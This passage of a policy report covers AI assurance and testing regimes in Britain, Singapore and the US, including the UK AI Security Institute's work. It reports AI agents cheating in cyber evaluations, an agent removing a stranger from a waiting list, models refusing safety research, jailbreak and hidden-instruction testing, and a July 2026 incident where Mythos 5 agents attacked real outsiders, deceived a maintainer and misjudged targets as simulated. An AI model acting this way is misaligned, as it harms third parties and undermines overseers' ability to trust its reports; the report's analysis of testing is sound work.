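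Skilled testers are also scarce. A tester may need to know machine learning, law and technical standards, and few people know all three. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

Even skilled testers may not get the information they need. Some companies refuse to hand over training data or models to protect trade secrets. Others don't know what a tester needs and fear giving away too much, or never kept proper records. DSIT suggested guidelines on what to share, and secure computing environments in which a tester can examine a system without taking confidential material away. The UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such an environment.

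The last obstacle is that outside testers struggle to invent tests for new systems because they seldom see how developers build them. Investors also have little reason to fund this work.

### Qualified people before certified products

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of testing.

| Option | What the approval covers | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | A person's skills and knowledge | Testing firms can show that their staff are qualified | It needs training courses and qualifications that are still missing |
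| Certify processes | One procedure, such as a bias audit | Different firms would test more consistently | It is slow and costly, and makes procedures harder to change |
| Accredit firms | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Buyers get a recognised mark of credibility | There are few standards to accredit against |

DSIT chose to start with the professionals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains that professionalising a field usually means introducing training or certification, and can also include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. DSIT modelled its approach on the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a standard of competence for people who work in cybersecurity, but thought it too early to create a regulated profession like dentistry or law.

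DSIT postponed the other two options mainly because the market was not mature enough. If experts still disagree about how to test a chatbot, a certified procedure may give a false impression of consensus. It also pointed to the slow and costly evaluations under the Common Criteria.

This caution makes sense for chatbots but less sense for systems with narrower tasks. Standards for performance testing and bias audits already exist, as DSIT acknowledged, and TÜV AUSTRIA has shown how to measure an error rate to a stated level of confidence. The department could have started certifying that one procedure while it waited for agreement on the rest.

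DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the plan, although it said its approach would complement a certification scheme if one emerged. The plan could eventually help a British hospital find a qualified person to test the door camera, but it would not specify what the camera must achieve or require the manufacturer to hand over the model.

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund has £11 million, about 1% of DSIT's estimate of the market's yearly value. It is meant for new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI systems, and DSIT planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026. The fund does not cover routine tests, so a small hospital would still have to pay the fee itself.

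### After the change of government

Keir Starmer's Labour government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, and the official website now labels it as a paper of that government. Parts of the plan have continued, at least outside the ministry.

The AI Assurance Consortium started work on June 9, 2026, with DSIT's support. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the technology industry association techUK, the consortium has three tasks for its first year: to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills needed for different assurance jobs, and map the information that testers need from their clients. A professional certificate could follow. In *One year on*, its announcement of a summit on the roadmap's four areas of work, techUK expects the certificate to begin with AI auditing.

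BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared. It knows how to set up a profession, but it is not neutral on whether Britain needs another, because as a professional body it might well run part of the register.

It is unclear whether the new government has committed to any of this. The consortium could finish its three tasks with little public money, because they are mostly writing documents. The £11 million fund is more at risk, since new ministers can redirect money that their predecessors announced but had not spent.

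### Cyber Resilience Test Facilities

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already licenses private laboratories to test the security of connected products. It announced the programme in May 2025 (techUK, *NCSC announce new measures to boost confidence in cyber resilience*, 2025). The programme launched that July with three laboratories, including the security company NCC Group (NCC Group, 2025), and the number later rose to four.

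The fourth test facility belongs to AMR CyberSecurity. Its parent company, Infinum, says in *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities* that the NCSC approves only organisations with proven technical expertise, robust assessment processes and operational independence. These are the right requirements. But Infinum is advertising the approval, and it does not explain how the NCSC checks the independence of a laboratory that depends on manufacturers for its income.

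The facilities assess products against principles instead of a fixed list of tests. NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) contains 18 principles under five themes: secure design and development, security of the build environment, deployment and maintenance, communication with customers, and the features of the particular product. Each principle describes an ideal and comes with several claims that a manufacturer can support with evidence.

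For example, one principle is to protect sensitive data and the integrity of the product. For the door camera, the manufacturer would have to support claims such as these:

- It has identified and documented all types of sensitive data, including the staff photographs.
- The camera verifies its firmware when it loads it.
- The camera verifies remote commands that affect its operation before it acts on them.

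The assessor can read documents, interview engineers, and audit test plans and results. Suppose the camera verifies its firmware but accepts remote commands from anyone. The assessor works out what the missing evidence means for the principle and reports the risk that an outsider could unlock the drug store over the network. The camera would fail a strict checklist, but this report gives no overall pass or fail.

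This approach suits unusual products, because the NCSC does not need to write a separate profile for every type of device. A manufacturer can also reuse evidence about its development process when it submits another product. However, somebody has to interpret the report. A large hospital's security team may prefer a clear description of a risk to a certificate, but a small clinic with no such team may not know whether the risk is acceptable. Two facilities could also judge the same weakness differently.

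Manufacturers may assess themselves against the principles or hire a facility to do it. The NCSC says in *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* that the choice depends on how much confidence the user needs. A hospital should ask who examined the evidence, because "assessed against the NCSC's principles" could mean that only the manufacturer examined it.

ML products can take part if they connect to a network, but the NCSC's tests do not assess how well a product performs its intended function. An assessor would therefore not check whether the camera recognises the head pharmacist or lets in a thief wearing printed glasses. None of the claims mentions training data or learned models, but a few could still help. One requires manufacturers to identify and test third-party components, and an assessor could reasonably apply it to a face-recognition model bought from another company.

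The assessment also assumes a "commodity" threat, roughly an attacker with widely available tools, and focuses on software. Manufacturers who expect stronger attackers must request a separate hardware review.

The first products evaluated were conventional. GRC Solutions, which says it completed the first evaluation, worked with a large maker of security products, and Becrypt had its operating system evaluated. A facility could test the door camera's login and video connection roughly as a Common Criteria laboratory does, but the hospital would need someone else to test the model.

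### The British Standards Institution's schemes

One candidate is the British Standards Institution, which shares its initials with the German BSI. In October 2026 it launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models, and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

The biometric scheme is for companies that need an outside assessment under the EU's AI Act. The British Standards Institution (2026) reports that it obtained temporary accreditation for this work from the Dutch accreditation council in March 2026. Accreditation alone does not make the institution a notified body. Because the UK has left the EU, it has to do this work from a member state.

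The language model scheme is not based on any law. It covers models that a company has adapted for its own use, such as a hospital's chatbot for patients. The British Standards Institution's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes an independent technical test of the model's outputs against defined, measurable criteria. The institution's list of AI services also includes tests of manufacturers' claims about performance, bias and robustness, and a certificate for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The agent certificate covers security as well as safety and reliability.

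The institution has already tested a product similar to the door camera, a face recognition system that Corsight sells to police forces and transport operators, among others. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*, the testers ran the system on controlled datasets, compared its results for different groups of people and checked how it handled poor-quality data. They also looked at how the company manages the system over its lifetime.

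This is much more useful to a hospital than the certificate Corsight also holds for its management. The testers examined the model's behaviour, which LNE's process certificate and the NCSC's scheme both leave out. But tests with poor-quality pictures don't show how the model handles attacks, so before relying on the mark, the hospital should ask whether the testers also attacked the model. It should also ask which version they tested.

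BSI also certifies AI management systems, with accreditation from UKAS and its Dutch counterpart, RvA (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025). One organisation can therefore sell a company a management certificate, a performance test and an assessment for the European market. This is convenient for the company, but it also means the organisation would lose more business if the company left.

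### Singapore's pilot

Singapore began by testing products and considered the testers' credentials later. In February 2025, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May they had paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

The organisations came from ten industries, including banking and health care, and the participants were based in Singapore and eight other places. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, twelve of the applications were for internal use and five for outside users. A person remained involved in the process in twelve of the applications.

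The pilot's rules required each application to be in use or intended for use, and the tester could not belong to the organisation that built or used it. According to the AI Verify Foundation, testers had to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it. They also had to run technical tests rather than only review the company's procedures.

The participants found it difficult to decide what to test. Most cared about accuracy and robustness, the rules for their own industry, and harmful content. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said afterwards that running tests and computing numbers was easy, but choosing the tests and interpreting the results was hard.

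Ready-made test collections were of little use except for checking whether public chatbots produced harmful content. Testers usually had to write questions for each application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated rare situations. People or a second language model then judged the answers. A model can judge thousands of answers cheaply but makes mistakes, so the foundation recommends that human experts calibrate it.

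The foundation also advises testers to check the steps inside an application as well as the final answer. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports a later case in which an AI agent in Australia, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent booked the class might have recorded a success. IMDA's guide for testing agents, published in October 2026, therefore covers the tools an agent uses, the information it reads, and whether it stays within its permissions.

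### A hospital chatbot

Changi General Hospital in Singapore took part in more than one round of testing. The pilot's closing event included a demonstration of the hospital's AI for analysing colonoscopies, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Singapore Unveils Insights from world's first technical testing of real world applications*. In a later round, the hospital worked with the testing firm Guardrails AI on a chatbot for junior doctors. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) describes the chatbot as a tool for looking up the SingHealth hospital group's guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and medication doses.

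IMDA's guidance for testing such applications covers four common risks. Here, the chatbot might invent a dose, produce unsuitable content, reveal confidential information or obey a hidden instruction. To test for invented doses, senior doctors could write questions with known answers, such as the highest safe dose of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys. If the chatbot gave a wrong dose, the testers would check whether it had found the wrong guideline or misread the right one, because each error needs a different fix.

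To test whether the chatbot follows hidden instructions, testers could add a line to a guideline document telling it to double every dose, then see whether its answers change. For a hospital, this test matters as much as the accuracy test, since many people may be able to edit the documents the chatbot reads.

The hospital also has to define what counts as a good answer. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI has said that companies must be meticulous in defining both good answers and forbidden behaviour. No doctor would use a chatbot that avoided giving wrong doses by refusing every question about them.

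### From the pilot to a sandbox

On July 7, 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Tests last up to three months and lead to a published case study, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By mid-2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications. This total probably includes the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13.

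The sandbox is mainly a matchmaking service, though its name may suggest a protected place for experiments. The AI Verify Foundation introduces the two parties, who agree on the work and the price between themselves. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), testing takes place on one party's premises or systems, and neither IMDA nor the foundation runs the tests.

The programme is mostly for applications that use large language or multimodal models, but exceptions are possible for older image and video technology. The door camera might therefore qualify if the foundation would learn something new from testing it.

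Regulators may observe unless a participant objects. The results stay confidential unless the participants share them. The published case studies explain the methods and practical difficulties but need not include the results. Other testers can learn from them how to examine a hospital chatbot, but another hospital considering the same chatbot may not learn whether it gave the right doses, and there is no certificate it can ask for.

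AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot wanted two testers examining the same system to reach the same result. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers standard test sets and deliberate attacks, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

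### Accrediting the testers

The participants had also asked for an accreditation scheme, and Singapore announced one in May 2026. The first five accredited firms, named on October 14, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. People from AIDX and Resaro were among those who had publicly asked for common standards or accreditation after the pilot.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks a firm's technical competence, track record, finances, capacity and scope of business before accrediting it, and expects a commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation lasts twelve months, after which the firm must apply again. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation covers only specified kinds of testing, so a firm accredited to test chatbots is not automatically recognised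 for other kinds.

Yearly renewal is sensible because methods in this field quickly become outdated. The foundation also charges testers nothing, so it does not lose income when it rejects one. But it wants the market to grow and introduces accredited firms to possible customers, which gives it a reason to accredit enough of them.

The foundation says an accredited firm's report covers an agreed set of risks at the time of the test and does not guarantee that the system is safe. If a hospital connects its chatbot to patient records after the test, the result does not cover the new connection.

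### When the tested company pays

In both countries, companies choose and pay the testers who examine them, which gives testers the same reason to be lenient as Common Criteria laboratories. Singapore's sandbox does not remove this incentive, because participants choose their partners through what the AI Verify Foundation calls "commercial discussions".

The strength of the temptation depends on why the company wants the test. A hospital testing its own chatbot before giving it to doctors wants to find any wrong doses, while a manufacturer that needs a report for its brochure would prefer a favourable one. The sandbox serves both purposes. Changi General Hospital tested a tool for its own staff, while the recruitment company impress.ai had its hiring assistant tested, and the foundation offers all participants publicity.

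The best evidence that fees distort results comes from pollution control. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied private auditors who measured factories' emissions. The factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported values just below the legal limit when the true values were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

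The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Testing a chatbot also allows more freedom in choosing the questions than measuring smoke does, which could make leniency easier to hide. There seems to be no comparable experiment with AI testers, and the complaint that manufacturers shop around for lenient Common Criteria laboratories is not quantitative evidence.

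The usual defence of letting clients pay their testers is that accreditation or professional rules keep the testers honest. UKAS checks impartiality as well as competence, and the NCSC requires its facilities to be independent. Accountants, whose clients also pay them, rely on similar rules. ICAEW, their British professional body, welcomed DSIT's attention to independence and ethics in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). It also suggested that an existing international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, could apply to AI, perhaps with additions. ICAEW has an interest in the outcome because its members could sell such work.

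This defence is plausible because a tester would lose more customers by losing its accreditation than by annoying one client. But the threat of losing accreditation works only if somebody discovers the lenient tests. Singapore's published criteria for accreditation do not mention financial ties between tester and client, although Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said in May 2026 that accreditation would let firms prove their independence. The first accreditations are less than two months old, which is far too recent to show whether they change how testers behave.

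Singapore could check the work of its private testers fairly cheaply. Each year, the foundation could pick a few tested applications at random and pay a second firm that the client did not choose to test them again. If the second firm regularly found serious faults that the first had missed, the foundation would know that there was a problem with either competence or independence. In 2025 it was working towards subsidising part of the testers' fees, but it planned to give the money to the companies under test. This would make testing cheaper, and those companies would still choose their testers.

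## The UK AI Security Institute and its dependence on company consent

Britain leaves the testing of ordinary AI products to private firms, but a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests the frontier models on which many of those products run, in some cases before their release. It reports its findings to the developers and the government. It does not issue certificates, so a hospital that builds a patient chatbot on one of these models cannot ask the institute to approve the chatbot. The institute also cannot make a developer hand over an unreleased model, so testing before release depends on the developer's consent.

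### A directorate without legal powers

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as AI-assisted weapons development, cyber-attacks and fraud. The UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, so it is part of a ministry, unlike Switzerland's NTC, which is a separate legal body.

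The institute has no regulatory powers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give it binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that the institute was committed to scientific research into the most serious emerging risks. The UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. It wants to work out good practice with them, which could later inform formal standards.

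Computer Weekly reported that a minister had told the Lords the UK AI Security Institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, although the institute's website still places it in DSIT. Being closer to the prime minister may help it get attention within government, but would give it no more power over a developer in California.

The government allotted the institute £240 million in its 2025 spending plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Those plans cover three years of day-to-day spending and four years of investment, so this is £60 million to £80 million a year, roughly the amount Bitkom wants for Germany's new institute.

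DSIT (2026) reports in its annual accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers. If the number is still close to 100, the budget is at least £600,000 a year per person, far more than a salary. Computing power probably makes up much of the difference. The institute also gives grants, and with its partners it has raised £27 million for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended.

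*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) acknowledges that the institute pays less than private companies do. The institute has still hired senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It advertises large computing resources and priority access to the best models. Access to models therefore helps it recruit as well as test, and some staff might leave if developers stopped sharing their models.

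Because the institute is publicly funded, it avoids the usual conflict of interest that comes from collecting fees from the companies it tests. But a developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model, which for such an institute may be a worse threat than losing a fee. There is no sign that this has made the institute timid. In 2026 it published unflattering results about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, though outsiders cannot see what it decided not to publish.

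### From the access agreement to the published result

The institute needs the developer's agreement to evaluate a model before release. DSIT's accounts record access agreements with the major frontier developers and tests of more than 30 of the most advanced models. The UK AISI explained in 2024 that in its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

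The agreements can give testers much more access than a paying customer gets. The UK AISI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A developer can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Testers use the unfiltered model to find out what it can do, and the filtered model to check whether an attacker could still reach those capabilities.

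To test an AI agent's hacking skills, the institute's engineers build a "cyber range", a simulated network that resembles a real company's. They give the agent a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it work through many steps on its own. They repeat the test because the same agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next.

The result also depends on how much computing power the agent is allowed to use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's view that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that the most informative tests may be expensive. An agent that fails with a small budget might still succeed if a criminal gives it a larger one.

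Testers must check how an agent got its answer. In July 2026 the UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that takes an unintended shortcut to the protected data may pass without having the skill the test was meant to measure. Automatic scoring is therefore not enough, and the institute has published software to help people read the long records of what agents did.

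According to Computer Weekly, the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that many models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from 5% in 2023. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

Such a result would be hard to turn into a certificate, because nobody has set a limit on how good at hacking a model may be. The skill that lets a model break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital find the weakness first. A certifier of the door camera can require that it admit fewer than 1% of strangers, but there is no comparable number for GPT-5.5. The developer and the government can use the result to decide how strong the safeguards must be and who should have the model.

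Safeguard tests are closer to ordinary security work. Testers try to get a filtered model to answer requests it should refuse, and look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a method that works for many requests. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique for finding such jailbreaks. The technique worked even against the best defended systems.

The testers report the flaws to the developer, which can repair them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. In September 2025, Anthropic described one case in which British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak. The company restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. Finding flaws that developers then repair is the institute's most direct contribution to security, because every customer of the repaired model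 benefits, including hospitals unaware of the institute.

The public learns less from an evaluation than the developer does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes in detail a test of whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. One was an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but that version and another Claude model often refused to take part in safety research. Such a report is useful to researchers and developers, but a hospital could not tell from it whether a chatbot built on Opus 4.5 would reveal a patient's records, because that depends on the hospital's own data, instructions and connected systems.

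### The cyber test of July 2026

In late July 2026, the institute compared a new cyber range with an existing one, testing seven models in 122 runs. The UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both choices were common in such tests.

In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The table shows the distribution of the cases.

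| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

Agents using Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of their runs. Agents using the five other models never did, but they had only 44 runs in total. By the arithmetic that TÜV AUSTRIA uses for its pass marks, 44 independent runs without a case rule out only a rate above 6.6% for the five models combined. The Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The 21% therefore applies to this test, and the model's general rate of misbehaviour may differ.

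The institute attributes the problem partly to its own staff. They had misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. But agents also went beyond those limits in some runs with correct instructions. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Staff had also accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider it quickly enough as the models improved.

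The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but security staff did not notice it until the morning of July 28, when general network monitoring alerted them to unusual data traffic. The institute had no system for monitoring this kind of evaluation while it ran. Within about an hour of the alert, it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the NCSC, according to Pinsent Masons.

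The institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It announced on October 1, in the UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most evaluation activity after finishing a first phase of security work with the NCSC's support. It had promised three changes in August and reported that it had now made them:

- Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and finer network controls limit what agents can reach.
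- Monitoring follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit the possible damage in advance, and check that the task has a permitted solution.

These measures are sensible, and some look obvious in hindsight. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought the institute clearly should have kept the models off the open internet, especially after a similar incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Their criticism is reasonable, although a test without internet access may underestimate what a real attacker could do.

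Other critics objected to the talk of "rogue" AI, since the evaluators had asked the agents to hack something. This objection is weaker, because a security firm that hires someone to break into a test network does not expect him to deceive strangers in the process, even if his contract doesn't forbid it. According to the same article, the institute published some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done after their own incidents. Outsiders can therefore judge how far the instructions invited the behaviour.

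### What the follow-up found

The institute also investigated why the model had behaved this way by replaying the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, 2026). In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

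This matters for anyone who uses a model's explanations as evidence. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent deletes a patient's appointment and records that the patient was a test entry. A monitor that accepts this explanation will miss the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The UK AISI (2026) also reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that Anthropic has improved them. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes it is not being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, called Mythos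 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The incident also shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. The government's summary of the first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Agents showed such behaviour about seven months later in one of the institute's tests.

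### Securing the tests themselves

A mistake in testing the door camera can do little harm to outsiders. But a capable AI agent tested with its safeguards off may attack other people's systems, so the laboratory has to protect the public from its tests as well as keep its own files secure.

The institute had anticipated part of this problem. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, the closed environments it uses for tests, had worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. It had also developed tests of whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In July, however, the institute overlooked this danger in its own routine. Its staff had already opened a route to the internet, so no agent had to break out.

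Evaluators may have access to unreleased models and know how the safeguards work, which also makes them attractive targets for spies and criminals. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, studied the security of this access and found that arrangements varied greatly between countries and companies, with no common framework or agreed vocabulary, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A developer that refuses to share a model for security reasons may therefore have a reasonable argument, even if refusing also serves its own interests.

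Smaller institutes would find these precautions expensive. The UK AISI had an in-house security team and several groups of engineers, yet most of its testing took two months to resume. If the NTC's planned 3.5 testers in Zug were to test agents that can act on the internet, they would first need live monitoring and tightly controlled networks. Zug's budget might cover the equipment but not the staff to monitor it.

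### The access dispute of September 2026

The riskiest tests were still on hold when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Two days later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

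An unnamed senior US official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The official did not cite the July incident as a reason. By this account, the US government wanted to go first and had no particular complaint about British testers.

The dispute did not stop the institute's work on American models. On September 28 it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute could also have bought access to the newly released models like any other customer, but it would then have tested them with their safeguards on, without the developers' inside information, and when attackers could already use them.

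The US government soon changed its mind. On October 11, seventeen days after *Politico*'s report, the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

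The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but it came just as two leading developers were releasing new models, when early access is most valuable. It also showed that a developer's goodwill is not enough to guarantee access. Anthropic and OpenAI had both worked with the institute for years, yet neither is reported to have resisted the request from Washington. A British hospital that relied on the institute to examine new models was in effect also relying on the White House.

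Britain could pass a law requiring companies to give the institute access to any model they sell in the country. The European Commission already has the power to demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act. A legal right would help against a reluctant company, but less against one whose government had told it to refuse. The company might delay its British release, leaving the hospital without a model. The institute could also lose some of the informal help it now gets, since a developer can hand over a model as the law requires without explaining how its safeguards work.

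The institute doesn't need a company's consent to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It has tested several Chinese ones, including Kimi K3, which it examined jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI. In 2026, it found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

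These figures give a rough idea of how useful early access is. If the institute learns that a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, hospitals and utilities may have four to seven months to prepare before a freely available model can do the same. If the institute could test only open models, it would learn of the danger at about the same time as criminals.

### Whether the institute should do more

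In their November 2026 proposal, written in a personal capacity, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should stop basing its plans on access it may lose and instead support Britain's private testing firms, which the government's assurance roadmap is supposed to develop. Other national institutes already use the institute's free evaluation software, Inspect. It could become the standard tool for private testing firms too, which would lower the cost of entering the market.

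They also want the institute to help define what testers must be able to do when they examine AI in critical infrastructure, where Britain may need domestic testing firms. The accreditation service UKAS could then certify firms that meet these requirements. The institute would also take up neglected research, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

The hospital with the patient chatbot would gain more from this than from another report on a frontier model. It could hire a firm from a recognised list, and that firm could use attack methods the institute had developed on the most capable systems. The roadmap begins with codes of ethics and descriptions of skills, so technical requirements of this kind would fill a gap.

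The economic argument for the proposal is less convincing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain's testing industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but DSIT's estimate was for 2035. An institute that helps firms win contracts may also become reluctant to point out their failures. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation faces the same difficulty.

There is a good case for the institute's present focus. Private firms can test a hospital's chatbot, but very few organisations can examine an unreleased model with its safeguards off. A state body can also draw on secret intelligence when it judges whether a model would help a weapons programme. The institute has little more than 100 technical staff, so assigning some to write requirements for hospital testers would leave fewer to study the next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the staff. They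 advise the institute not to become a research funder, although it already gives grants.

The government has begun to widen the institute's task, but in another direction. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the plans Narayan announced on October 12. The institute is to work with the NCSC and the ministry now responsible for digital policy on ways to respond to and contain incidents caused by AI agents. Ministers will also lead an effort to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems. Earlier exercises of this kind found more than 400 flaws, and officials then had them repaired.

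Narayan also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before Parliament. They are to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to ensure that someone can review the serious ones properly. Many details are still open. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the effect will depend on which organisations must report and what counts as an incident. She also argued that reporting is of little use if organisations don't monitor their agents, because they would discover incidents only weeks or months later. The institute's own agents were active for about three days before anyone noticed, which supports her argument.

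The two kinds of expansion would require different skills from the staff. Incident response is close to the institute's existing work, and staff got some practice at it in July. Supporting the private market would require people who understand hospitals, procurement and accreditation, and the institute has hired few people for that. It could still publish test methods that ordinary testing firms can use and leave accreditation to UKAS. That would give the hospital much of the benefit and take a modest amount of staff time.

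None of the measures Narayan announced would let the institute demand a model before release. However, the planned reviews of serious incidents could be an opportunity for Parliament to give the institute a narrower power to examine a model after it has caused serious harm in Britain. This power would be easier to defend than general access to unreleased models, because the developer would already be selling or using the model and investigators would have a specific event to explain.

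## The US testing centre and government influence over model releases

The American counterpart of the UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests frontier models with their developers' consent. CAISI cannot stop a release, but in 2026 other parts of the US government made one developer withdraw two models and persuaded a second developer to delay the release of another. A hospital whose patient chatbot runs on an American model therefore depends both on the test results and on how US officials act on them.

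### A small centre in a large agency

CAISI is part of NIST, a standards agency in the Department of Commerce that has no regulatory powers over AI. The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it and brought it closer to industry. Under his direction it became companies' primary point of contact in the government for testing, joint research and good practice on commercial AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

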